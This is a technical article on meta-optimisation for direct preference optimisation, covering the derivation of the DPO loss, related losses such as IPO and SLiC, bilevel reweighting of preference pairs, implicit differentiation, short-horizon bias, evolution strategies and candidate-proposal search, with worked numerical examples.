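# Meta-optimisation in direct preference optimisation

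## Direct preference optimisation and what a second level adds

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better one. A group based mainly at Stanford University published the method in May 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to fit a language model to people's preferences. Practitioners choose DPO's loss function and settings by hand. Meta-optimisation adds a second procedure that makes some of these choices. The procedure trains a model under one choice, measures how good the resulting model is, and uses the measurement to choose again.

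DPO made this kind of fine-tuning feasible for open research groups, and developers still use it. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from 2025, as models whose developers trained with DPO or a closely related method. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model, but that most laboratories have the engineers to get higher peak performance from other methods.

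### Preference pairs and the two stages of RLHF

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). To learn anything general from such pairs, one needs an assumption about what lies behind the choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a number, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

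$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, people pick each one half the time. When one answer's reward is higher by 1, they pick it 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 3, 95%.

RLHF uses this model in two stages. In the first, developers train a reward model, often a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. In the second, they train the language model itself, written $\pi_\theta$ and often called the policy, to produce answers with high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting from where it began:

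$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and β controls how strongly the divergence is penalised. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones in its training data.

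The second stage is the difficult one because the model has to write new answers throughout training. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also needs separate reward and value networks, which can each be as large as the model itself (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023, *SLiC-HF*).

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got rid of the second stage by solving it on paper. Move the KL penalty inside the average and divide by $-\beta$. The task is now to minimise

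$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log q(y)\big], \qquad q(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This would be a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $q$, except that $q$ does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

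The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

In practice $Z(x)$ is out of reach, since the sum runs over every possible answer. But the formula also works backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

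$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z$ term is identical in both, so it cancels. Put the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$, maximise the probability of the labels that people gave, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

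Direct preference optimisation uses no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It needs only four log-probabilities per preference pair. The implied reward $\hat r$ is β times the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A pair's margin is the implied reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

For example, suppose β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −40. Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. If training then moves the two log-probabilities to −48 and −43, the log-ratios become +2 and −3, the implied rewards become 0.2 and −0.3, and the margin becomes 0.5. The loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$.

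A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighting each pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore count for less. In the example, the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

The same example shows that the loss can improve without giving people what they want from the model. By the margin, the model now orders the pair correctly, yet it is still $e^{5}$, or about 148, times likelier to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. Log-probabilities of −52 for the chosen answer and −47 for the rejected one would also give a margin of 0.5, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than it was at the start. Lambert points to this drift in a real run on a small Olmo model, where the margin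 widened while the chosen answers' log-probability could still fall. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that driving the DPO loss towards the lowest value any predictor could reach also maximises one kind of accuracy, the share of pairs in which training raises the preferred answer relative to the other, compared with the reference model. They add that this accuracy alone does not establish that the model writes better answers. A second measurement, taken on the finished model, could help to check this.

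### Other losses of the same form

Write $\rho$ for the difference between the two log-ratios, so that the margin is $\beta\rho$. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observed that DPO and several of its rivals differ only in the scalar function $f$ that they apply to the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\beta\rho_\theta)\big]$$

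The function $f$ must slope downwards at zero so that the first steps of training widen the margin in the right direction. DPO, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) each use a different $f$.

| Method | $f(z)$, with $z=\beta\rho$ | $z=0$ | $z=0.5$ | $z=3$ | Effect on a pair at $z=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.049 | margin keeps growing, slowly |
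| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | margin shrinks |

The last column is why IPO was developed. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) considered a case where everybody prefers one answer to another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a unanimous preference requires an infinite gap in reward, so the optimal policy gives the other answer a probability of zero whatever the value of β, and the KL penalty no longer works. Small samples make this common, because even if only 80% of people prefer an answer, three out of three raters will choose it about half the time.

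Their remedy was to maximise the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1, instead of its log-odds, which can grow without limit. The resulting loss is a squared error between $\rho$ and a target of $1/(2\beta)$. The table's version is the same loss with β doubled and a constant factor dropped. Every pair gets the same target, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes, so IPO pushes harder on pairs where the true difference is small and holds back on pairs where it is large.

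The original SLiC loss, by Zhao and colleagues, used a hinge to compare the model's own log-probabilities for the two answers, without a reference model. A separate cross-entropy term kept the model near its starting point. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Liu and colleagues later divided the model's probabilities by the reference model's, and only that version fits the general form.

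Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that the choice of $f$ matters less than the choice of β. They trained summarisation models with six different losses, swept β for each, and scored checkpoints with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which they treated as ground truth. The best performance was similar for every loss, and the models reached it at a similar distance from the reference model. The β needed to reach it differed, at about 1 for the squared losses and closer to 10 for most of the others. In a second test, with a PaLM 2 model as judge on 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally and β appeared to matter more.

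This is partly because, near the start of training, any smooth $f$ behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. That factor is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for DPO's logistic loss, so DPO needs a β about twice as large to keep the model equally close to the reference model. Some of the improvement from searching over loss functions at a fixed β may therefore come from effectively changing β. However, both tests used one task and a few textbook losses, so they don't show how more unusual functions would behave.

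One limit lies in $\rho$, so no choice of $f$ removes it. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that they prefer A to C 84% of the time. If the real figure is 70%, no reward function fits all three comparisons, even though people rank the answers consistently. Wills and colleagues proved that preferences fit the model if and only if the log-odds around every such triangle of answers sum to zero. They also proved that when the sums are not zero, a larger network does not reduce the error that remains. An outer level that adjusts $f$ or β still uses differences between scores, so it has the same limit.

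### What people still choose by hand

The general form can be written with everything that somebody has to decide before training begins:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma(\theta) = \sum_{i\in D} w_i\, f\big(\beta\,\rho_i(\theta;\pi_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \text{minimised for } K \text{ steps}$$

- The function $f$. DPO's logistic loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model, and other assumptions lead to other losses.
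- β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. There their model beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, against 57% for PPO, and they remark that they had not tuned β in any meaningful way.
- The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is normally the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. Where that model was not available, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a substitute on the chosen answers alone.
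- The weight $w_i$ of each pair. Plain DPO gives every pair the same one. (The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ in the gradient is a separate matter, since it follows from $f$.)
- The data $D$: which prompts, whose answers, whose labels. Most DPO datasets now carry labels from a strong language model, according to Lambert, who also thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the data and the base model.
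- The stopping point $K$. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human-labelled pairs, the loss fell as it should while the summaries kept getting longer. They used a ranking model to pick the best checkpoint, which then beat the reference summaries 83% of the time by that same ranking model's count.

That last case shows the basic pattern of meta-optimisation. The researchers could not tell from the loss when to stop training, so they measured the trained model another way and used that measurement to decide.

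### The two-level problem

Collect whatever is open to change into one symbol, the outer variable $\gamma$. It might be β alone, or the entire function $f$, or a weight for each of a hundred thousand pairs. The inner level is the ordinary training run: start from $\theta_0$, take $K$ steps on the loss $\mathcal{L}_\gamma$, and end with parameters $\theta_K(\gamma)$. The outer level picks $\gamma$ by the result:

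$$\gamma^* = \arg\max_\gamma\; \mathbb{E}\big[\eta\big(\pi_{\theta_K(\gamma)}\big)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the outer score, such as a benchmark result or the negative loss on separate validation pairs, and the average is over the randomness of training. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in this form for the case where $\gamma$ describes a loss function.

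In this formula, $\eta$ must be something other than the training loss. If the outer level could choose $\gamma$ to make $\mathcal{L}_\gamma$ small, it would set every weight $w_i$ to zero, which would give a perfect loss but teach the model nothing. The inner run also stops after $K$ steps and seldom reaches a minimum. DPO and RLHF are equivalent at the minimum, but Tang and colleagues caution that training need not get there. The outer score applies to the model that training produces, whether or not it has reached the minimum.

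RLHF had two optimisations, one for the reward model and one for the policy, and DPO's appeal was that it merged them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this removed a useful safeguard, because in practice a separate reward model underfits its labels, which keeps the rewards finite and the policy close to its reference. Meta-optimisation adds a second optimisation again, but in a different place. Developers fit a reward model to preference pairs before they train the policy, so they don't know how the policy will turn out. An outer level surrounds the policy's training and evaluates the trained policy, so it can correct for faults that appear only there, such as runaway length. It also depends entirely on $\eta$, which is usually another proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people want). This creates a second place for over-optimisation, where the proxy keeps improving after the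 thing it stands for has stopped.

### What counts as an outer level

Tuning β by hand is the simplest outer level. One such search trains a model at each of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, scores all four on validation prompts and keeps the best. Here β is the outer variable and the validation result is the outer score. Each value tried requires a complete training run, which is manageable for one setting but impractical for a hundred thousand weights, so larger problems need a way to learn from a run that takes less compute.

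The dozens of hand-designed DPO variants have no outer level in their training. Someone chooses a change to the loss and keeps it fixed throughout. Conservative DPO softens the labels to allow for mistakes, offset DPO requires a wider margin where the preference is stronger, and SimPO drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the answer's length. Researchers who try ten variants on a benchmark and publish the best one are in effect running an outer level by hand, so published hand-designed losses have already been through some selection on benchmark scores.

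Repeated rounds of DPO become meta-optimisation only when the outcome of one round alters the procedure for the next, for instance if β goes up because the model drifted too far. Repetition alone works by having the model write new answers after each round, having a judge label them, and resuming training on the new pairs. This changes the data but not the loss or the rule that produces the data, so it adds no outer level.

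*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) is the hardest case to place. It evolved a population of 32 adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen 7-billion-parameter model) over 50 generations. Each generation, it scored every adapter for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, favoured the better and more unusual ones, and made new adapters by adding random noise and blending pairs of old ones. With the same computing budget, EvoPref covered a median of 82.5% of its preference categories, against 70.0% for ORPO, the gradient-based method the paper singles out for comparison. On RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, EvoPref scored 75.5% and ORPO 75.0%. Some of the gain in coverage may arise because EvoPref returns many adapters, whereas an ordinary run returns one model.

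This algorithm evolves the model's own weights, so evolution replaces gradient descent at the inner level. It has a population, scores and selection, as an outer level might, but there is no training run inside its loop. The only outer level is a small one, a rule that adjusts the random noise. Every ten generations, the algorithm increases the noise if more than a fifth of the new adapters improved on their parents, and reduces it if fewer did. This rule counts as an outer level under the definition used here because it changes how the search proceeds based on the search's results.

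### Where the idea came from

Learned loss functions predate DPO. Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, replaced the usual loss with a small neural network of two hidden layers. An inner loop trained a model to minimise the network's output, and an outer loop adjusted the network so that the updated model did better on a standard measure such as mean squared error. They trained the loss on a single task, fitting one sine curve, and then used it to train new models on ten others. They report that overall their learned losses improved on the original ones in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Earlier work included evolved policy gradients, which used evolution to search for a loss, and a "teacher" network that set the parameters of a hand-designed loss.

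Around the same time, researchers in supervised learning used the same two loops to learn a weight for each training example. The outer score was typically the loss on a small set of examples with trustworthy labels. Mislabelled examples received less weight because training on them increased that loss.

Both lines of work could score results against known correct answers, which preference learning lacks. Someone who fits a sine curve knows the right value at every point, so mean squared error on new points measures almost exactly what they care about. Open-ended prompts have no list of correct answers, so the outer score for a language model has to come from a judge or a benchmark that can itself be wrong.

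## How the outer level learns from a training run

Trying values one at a time, as in a search over β, works only for a few outer variables. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, put the limit for simple methods such as random search at about five settings. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials, often fails above a hundred settings. To weight every preference pair separately, the outer level needs an estimate of which direction to change all the weights at once, preferably without finishing a training run each time.

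The formulas below use an outer loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$, which is the outer score with its sign reversed, so that lower is better.

### Differentiating through one trial step

The cheapest estimate comes from a single step of training. Let pair $i$ have training loss $\ell_i$ and weight $w_i$, and take one gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta'(w) = \theta - \alpha\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

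Raising $w_i$ by a small amount moves $\theta'$ by that amount times $-\alpha\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$. The effect on the outer loss is the dot product of this movement with the outer loss's own gradient at the new parameters:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\alpha\, c_i, \qquad c_i = \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta')\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

Gradient descent on the weights subtracts this derivative, so $w_i$ rises when $c_i$ is positive. That happens when the two gradients point the same way, so a step to reduce the pair's own loss would also reduce the outer loss. The weight falls when the gradients point in opposite directions.

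Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, used this rule to train image classifiers on data with wrong labels. For each batch they started all the weights at zero, took one step on them, cut off any negative values and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derived the same rule for DPO. Their method, PACMR-DPO, is meant for preference data with wrong labels. It does not store a weight for each pair but computes the weights with a small network, whose parameters $\Theta$ are the outer variable. The chain rule then adds one factor:

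$$\nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = -\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\nabla_\Theta w_i(\Theta)$$

A positive $c_i$ therefore raises the weight of its own pair and of pairs that the network treats as similar. After updating the network, the algorithm discards the trial step, recomputes the weights and takes the real step from $\theta$.

Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant, which divides each parameter's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. *JURIST* (2026), a paper on training small models to judge computer code, repeats the derivation for these optimisers. The dot product becomes $\nabla\ell_i\cdot P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$, where $P$ holds the rescaling factors. Agreement between the two gradients still raises the weight, but it counts for more in parameters whose gradients are usually small.

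The same reasoning covers any other outer variable $\gamma$ that affects the outer loss only through training:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta')}{\partial\gamma} = -\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta')\cdot\frac{\partial}{\partial\gamma}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_\gamma(\theta)$$

Bechtle and colleagues trained their loss networks with this formula, where $\gamma$ stands for the network's parameters.

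### An example with three pairs

In a simple example, the model has a single parameter $\theta$, which measures how strongly it favours polite answers over rude ones and starts at zero. The training set has a clean pair, whose label marks the polite answer as better, and a flipped pair, whose label wrongly marks the rude answer as better. The outer level has one trusted pair, which also marks the polite answer as better. The margin is $\theta$ for the clean and trusted pairs and $-\theta$ for the flipped pair, so all three start at zero.

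The DPO loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$ has slope −0.5 at a margin of zero. As a function of $\theta$, the clean pair's gradient is therefore −0.5 and the flipped pair's is +0.5. With both weights at 1 these cancel, the trial step goes nowhere, and ordinary DPO would learn nothing from the two pairs. The outer pair's gradient is −0.5, which gives

$$c_{\text{clean}} = (-0.5)(-0.5) = 0.25, \qquad c_{\text{flipped}} = (-0.5)(0.5) = -0.25$$

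With both learning rates at 1, the clean pair's weight rises to 1.25 and the flipped pair's falls to 0.75. The real step then moves $\theta$ to 0.25.

| | Clean pair's weight | Flipped pair's weight | $\theta$ | Outer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After one round | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.576 |
| After two rounds | 1.43 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.444 |

In the second round, the flipped pair loses more weight than the clean pair gains. This is because the model now orders the flipped pair against its label, and DPO gives larger gradients to such pairs. The same property makes flipped labels harmful in ordinary DPO, since the labels that contradict what the model has learned have the largest effect on training.

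The calculation does not depend on which label is true. If the outer pair had carried the flipped label, every sign would have reversed and the clean pair would have lost its weight instead.

### Central differences and low-rank adapters

The quantity $c_i$ is awkward to compute for a large model. The trial step contains gradients, so software that differentiates through it has to take the gradient of a gradient and keep the intermediate results in memory. Ren and colleagues put the time required at about three times that of normal training. One could instead compute a separate gradient for every pair and take the dot products directly, but each gradient has as many entries as the model has trainable parameters.

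Qu and colleagues avoid both with a central difference. Write $d$ for the outer gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta')$. Then $c_i$ is the slope of the pair's loss along $d$, and one can measure a slope by moving a little way in each direction:

$$c_i \approx \frac{\ell_i(\theta+\varepsilon d)-\ell_i(\theta-\varepsilon d)}{2\varepsilon}$$

In the example, $d=-0.5$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the clean pair's loss is 0.718 at $\theta=-0.05$ and 0.668 at $\theta=0.05$. Dividing the difference of 0.05 by $2\varepsilon=0.2$ gives 0.25 again. The match is exact here because the margin starts at zero. In general, the error grows with $\varepsilon^2$, but if $\varepsilon$ is very small, rounding erases the difference.

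This method saves computation because one forward pass through each shifted copy of the model gives the losses for the whole batch. Two passes therefore give every $c_i$ in the batch without second derivatives.

The method still has to store $d$ and shift the parameters along it, which takes a lot of memory and computation for a model with billions of parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces both. It freezes the original model and, for each large matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the frozen weights. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in the Llama-2-7B model that Qu and colleagues used, has about 16.8 million entries. At their rank of 16, the two thin matrices have 131,072 entries in total, 128 times fewer. The direction $d$ and the shifts shrink by the same factor. The forward passes still go through the entire model, so LoRA saves much more memory than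 time.

Updating the outer level less often can save time. In *Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization*, Li, Zhou and Zhao (2026) updated their weighting rule once every 100 training steps and reported less than 5% extra training time. The rule has only seven parameters, so it probably needs fewer updates than a larger network would.

### Differentiating through longer stretches

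A pair's effect after one step may differ from its effect at the end of training. To follow it further, apply the trial-step calculation repeatedly. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, write the result as a recursion:

$$\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial w_i} = (I-\alpha H_{t-1})\frac{\partial\theta_{t-1}}{\partial w_i} - \alpha\nabla\ell_i(\theta_{t-1})$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Every step adds a new push from pair $i$ and shrinks the effect of earlier pushes, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

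The usual way to compute this gradient for many weights is to work backwards from the end of the run, which requires the model's state at every step. According to Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, the most direct approach would store terabytes even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and reruns the training between them to recover the others. For $T$ steps and a chosen constant $k$, it stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and runs the training $1+\log_k T$ times. With 1,000 steps and $k=10$, that means roughly 30 states and four runs. The gradient is exact if each rerun repeats the original data order and all other randomness.

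An exact gradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the gradients were often infinite and generally did not help. They traced this to the outer problem, in which the final score did not vary smoothly with the settings. They had to redesign the training routine before they could use the gradients to improve the settings.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used an intermediate approach. They split each run into segments, typically 5 to 10% of its length, and updated the weights after differentiating through each segment. Ten segments give ten weight updates for the compute of one training run, plus the compute needed for differentiation.

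### Implicit differentiation and influence functions

If training goes all the way to a minimum $\theta^*$, the path there no longer matters. At a minimum the weighted gradients sum to zero, $\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)=0$. When $w_i$ rises slightly, the minimum has to move so that the sum stays at zero. This gives

$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial w_i} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*), \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)$$

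This formula differs from the trial-step formula only in using the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ instead of the learning rate and in taking the gradients at a different point. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, a small extra push moves the minimum a long way, and $H^{-1}$ accounts for this.

Li and colleagues point out that this expression is the influence function that Koh and Liang formulated in 2017. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. An outer level for pair weights can therefore be understood as estimating each pair's influence on the outer loss and adjusting the pair's weight accordingly.

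Inverting the Hessian of $m$ parameters takes on the order of $m^3$ operations, which is out of the question for a language model. Lorraine and colleagues approximated the inverse with a Neumann series:

$$H^{-1} = \alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\alpha H)^j$$

Keeping only the first term reproduces the trial-step formula. Keeping $i$ terms is equivalent to differentiating through $i$ training steps taken near the minimum, but memory use does not grow with $i$. Lower curvature requires more terms. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a curvature of 1, the first term gives 10% of the true inverse and 44 terms give 99%. With a curvature of 0.01, the first term gives 0.1% and about 4,600 terms are needed to reach 99%.

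Implicit differentiation fits DPO poorly. DPO runs seldom reach a minimum, and there may not even be one to reach. In the three-pair example, full training would take the model to

$$\theta^* = \log\frac{w_{\text{clean}}}{w_{\text{flipped}}}$$

As the outer level correctly reduces the flipped pair's weight towards zero, $\theta^*$ goes to infinity. At zero weight, the loss no longer has the minimum that the outer level's formula assumes. The curvature of the DPO loss also drops, from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.045 at a margin of 3, so its inverse grows and magnifies any error in the gradients. IPO should be less affected because the curvature of its squared loss does not depend on the margin.

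### Short-horizon bias

An outer level that optimises over only a few training steps tends to favour settings that help immediately, even when they harm the finished model. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) called this short-horizon bias and studied it for the learning rate in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. The training loss can be pictured as a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Noise in the gradients bounces the model from side to side. A lower learning rate damps the bouncing, so the loss drops immediately, but it also slows progress along the floor, where most of the long-run improvement lies. Wu and colleagues found that even a horizon of 100 steps led to learning rates too small by orders of magnitude. In their simplified problem, the bias appeared only with both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, or with the same curvature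 and noise in every direction, optimising one step ahead gave the best schedule.

Data weights can go wrong even without noise. Das and colleagues constructed a one-parameter example with two sources of training data, the first pulling $\theta$ towards 0 and the second towards 1. The validation loss is lowest at 0, so the first source should get all the weight. But if $\theta$ starts far below 0, both sources pull it upwards, and the second pulls slightly harder because its target is further away. A step on the second source therefore lowers the validation loss more, so a one-step look-ahead keeps shifting weight to it until the first source's weight reaches zero. With a long enough look-ahead, the first source's weight can get as close to 1 as desired.

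Longer look-aheads leave fewer weight updates for the same amount of training. Das and colleagues proved that, for $N$ total training steps, the look-ahead with the best guarantee grows like $\log N$ when each step uses the full data and like $\sqrt{N\log N}$ when each step uses a random batch. The proofs require losses with a single well-curved minimum, which language models don't have, so they support looking further ahead but don't establish how many steps a DPO run needs.

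DPO has its own version of the bias, in β. Consider the one-parameter model with a margin of $\beta\theta$ and three clean pairs for every flipped one. The first gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, moves $\theta$ from zero to β, so a β of 0.5 moves the model five times as far as a β of 0.1. Full training moves $\theta$ to $(\log 3)/\beta$, which is 2.2 for a β of 0.5 and 11 for a β of 0.1. If the outer objective favours moving further from the reference model, an outer level that looks only one step ahead would therefore raise β when it should lower it. Adam's rescaling largely cancels the effect of β on the first step, which removes the misleading signal, but that step still doesn't show that β should be lowered.

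Driss and colleagues provide the closest evidence from real preference data. They trained reward models, whose loss has the same logistic form as DPO's, and found that shortening the segments towards single steps significantly harmed the result. They suggest this may partly explain earlier negative findings about learned weights. Bechtle and colleagues, however, found that updating their loss networks after every inner step worked better in practice than differentiating through a chain of steps. They used small models and restarted them often, so there were fewer long-run effects to misjudge.

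Constraining the weights can remove some of the bias. In plain gradient descent, halving every weight has the same effect as halving the learning rate, so a short-sighted outer level can slow training down if the weights are unconstrained. Ren and colleagues gave this as one reason for making the weights in each batch sum to one. This constraint doesn't prevent the outer level from giving more weight to the wrong source, as in the example of Das and colleagues.

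### Evolution strategies

All the methods so far need to differentiate the outer loss. Evolution strategies need only its value. Let $F(\gamma)$ be the outer score of a model trained with outer variable $\gamma$. Draw a random direction $u$ from a standard normal distribution, train one model at $\gamma+su$ and another at $\gamma-su$ for some small $s$, and compare their scores. The two-sided estimator averages over many such directions:

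$$\nabla F(\gamma) \approx \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{u}{2s}\big(F(\gamma+su)-F(\gamma-su)\big)\right]$$

This works because subtracting the two scores cancels whatever they have in common and leaves approximately $2s\,(u\cdot\nabla F)$. Multiplying that difference by $u/(2s)$ gives approximately $u\,(u\cdot\nabla F)$. The coordinates of $u$ are independent with variance 1, so the average of $u\,(u\cdot\nabla F)$ over all directions is $\nabla F$.

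The central difference used by Qu and colleagues looks similar but takes far less compute, because it shifts the model along one known direction and requires only two forward passes. Here, each shift applies to the training procedure, so each direction requires two training runs.

In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) used this estimator to search a family of losses they call Mirror Preference Optimization. For each outer step, they drew 128 directions and trained 256 agents in a physics simulator, then scored each agent by its average true reward over 100 attempts at the task. This is feasible for small simulated robots, but Li and colleagues needed about six hours on eight GPUs to train a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the 256 runs for a single outer step would take 64 days on the same machine.

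The estimate is also noisy. With $D$ outer variables and $n$ directions, the variance of the estimated gradient is about $D/n$ times the squared length of the true gradient, even if the scores contain no noise. With 100,000 pair weights, it would take about 100,000 directions for the signal to match the noise. Evolution strategies therefore suit a small set of outer variables, such as the parameters of a loss function or weighting rule.

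### Search by proposing candidates

The simplest procedure uses no gradient at the outer level. A program proposes a candidate, trains a model with it, records the score and proposes another. Grid search over β is one example. In Lu and colleagues' DiscoPOP method, a language model writes candidate loss functions as code and receives the scores of earlier attempts.

Testing each candidate takes one training run. The resulting score measures how good the candidate was but doesn't show which part to change, so the quality of the search depends heavily on the proposer. However, candidates can differ greatly from one another. A language model can replace a logarithm with a very different function in one step, whereas gradients can only adjust the numbers in a formula that someone has already chosen. Scores also vary by chance from run to run, so the best score is probably due partly to luck.

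### Cost, error and the choice of outer score

| Method | Cost of one outer step | Outer score | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial step | a few passes over one or two batches | needs a gradient | short-horizon bias |
| Whole run, with REPLAY | $1+\log_k T$ training runs | needs a gradient | infinite or unhelpful gradients |
| Implicit differentiation | one run to a minimum, plus the series | needs a gradient | no minimum reached; series cut short |
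| Evolution strategies | two runs per direction (256 for Alfano and colleagues) | any number | noise that grows with the number of outer variables |
| Proposed candidates | one run per candidate | any number | lucky scores; dependence on the proposer |

Gradient methods can only use scores that have a gradient, which is a handicap for language models. A win rate depends on sampled text and a judge's verdict, and neither changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Gradient methods therefore usually use the DPO loss on trusted pairs as the outer loss. That loss depends only on margins, so the outer levels that need the least compute are likely to miss faults that don't show up in the margin, such as a chosen answer becoming less likely.

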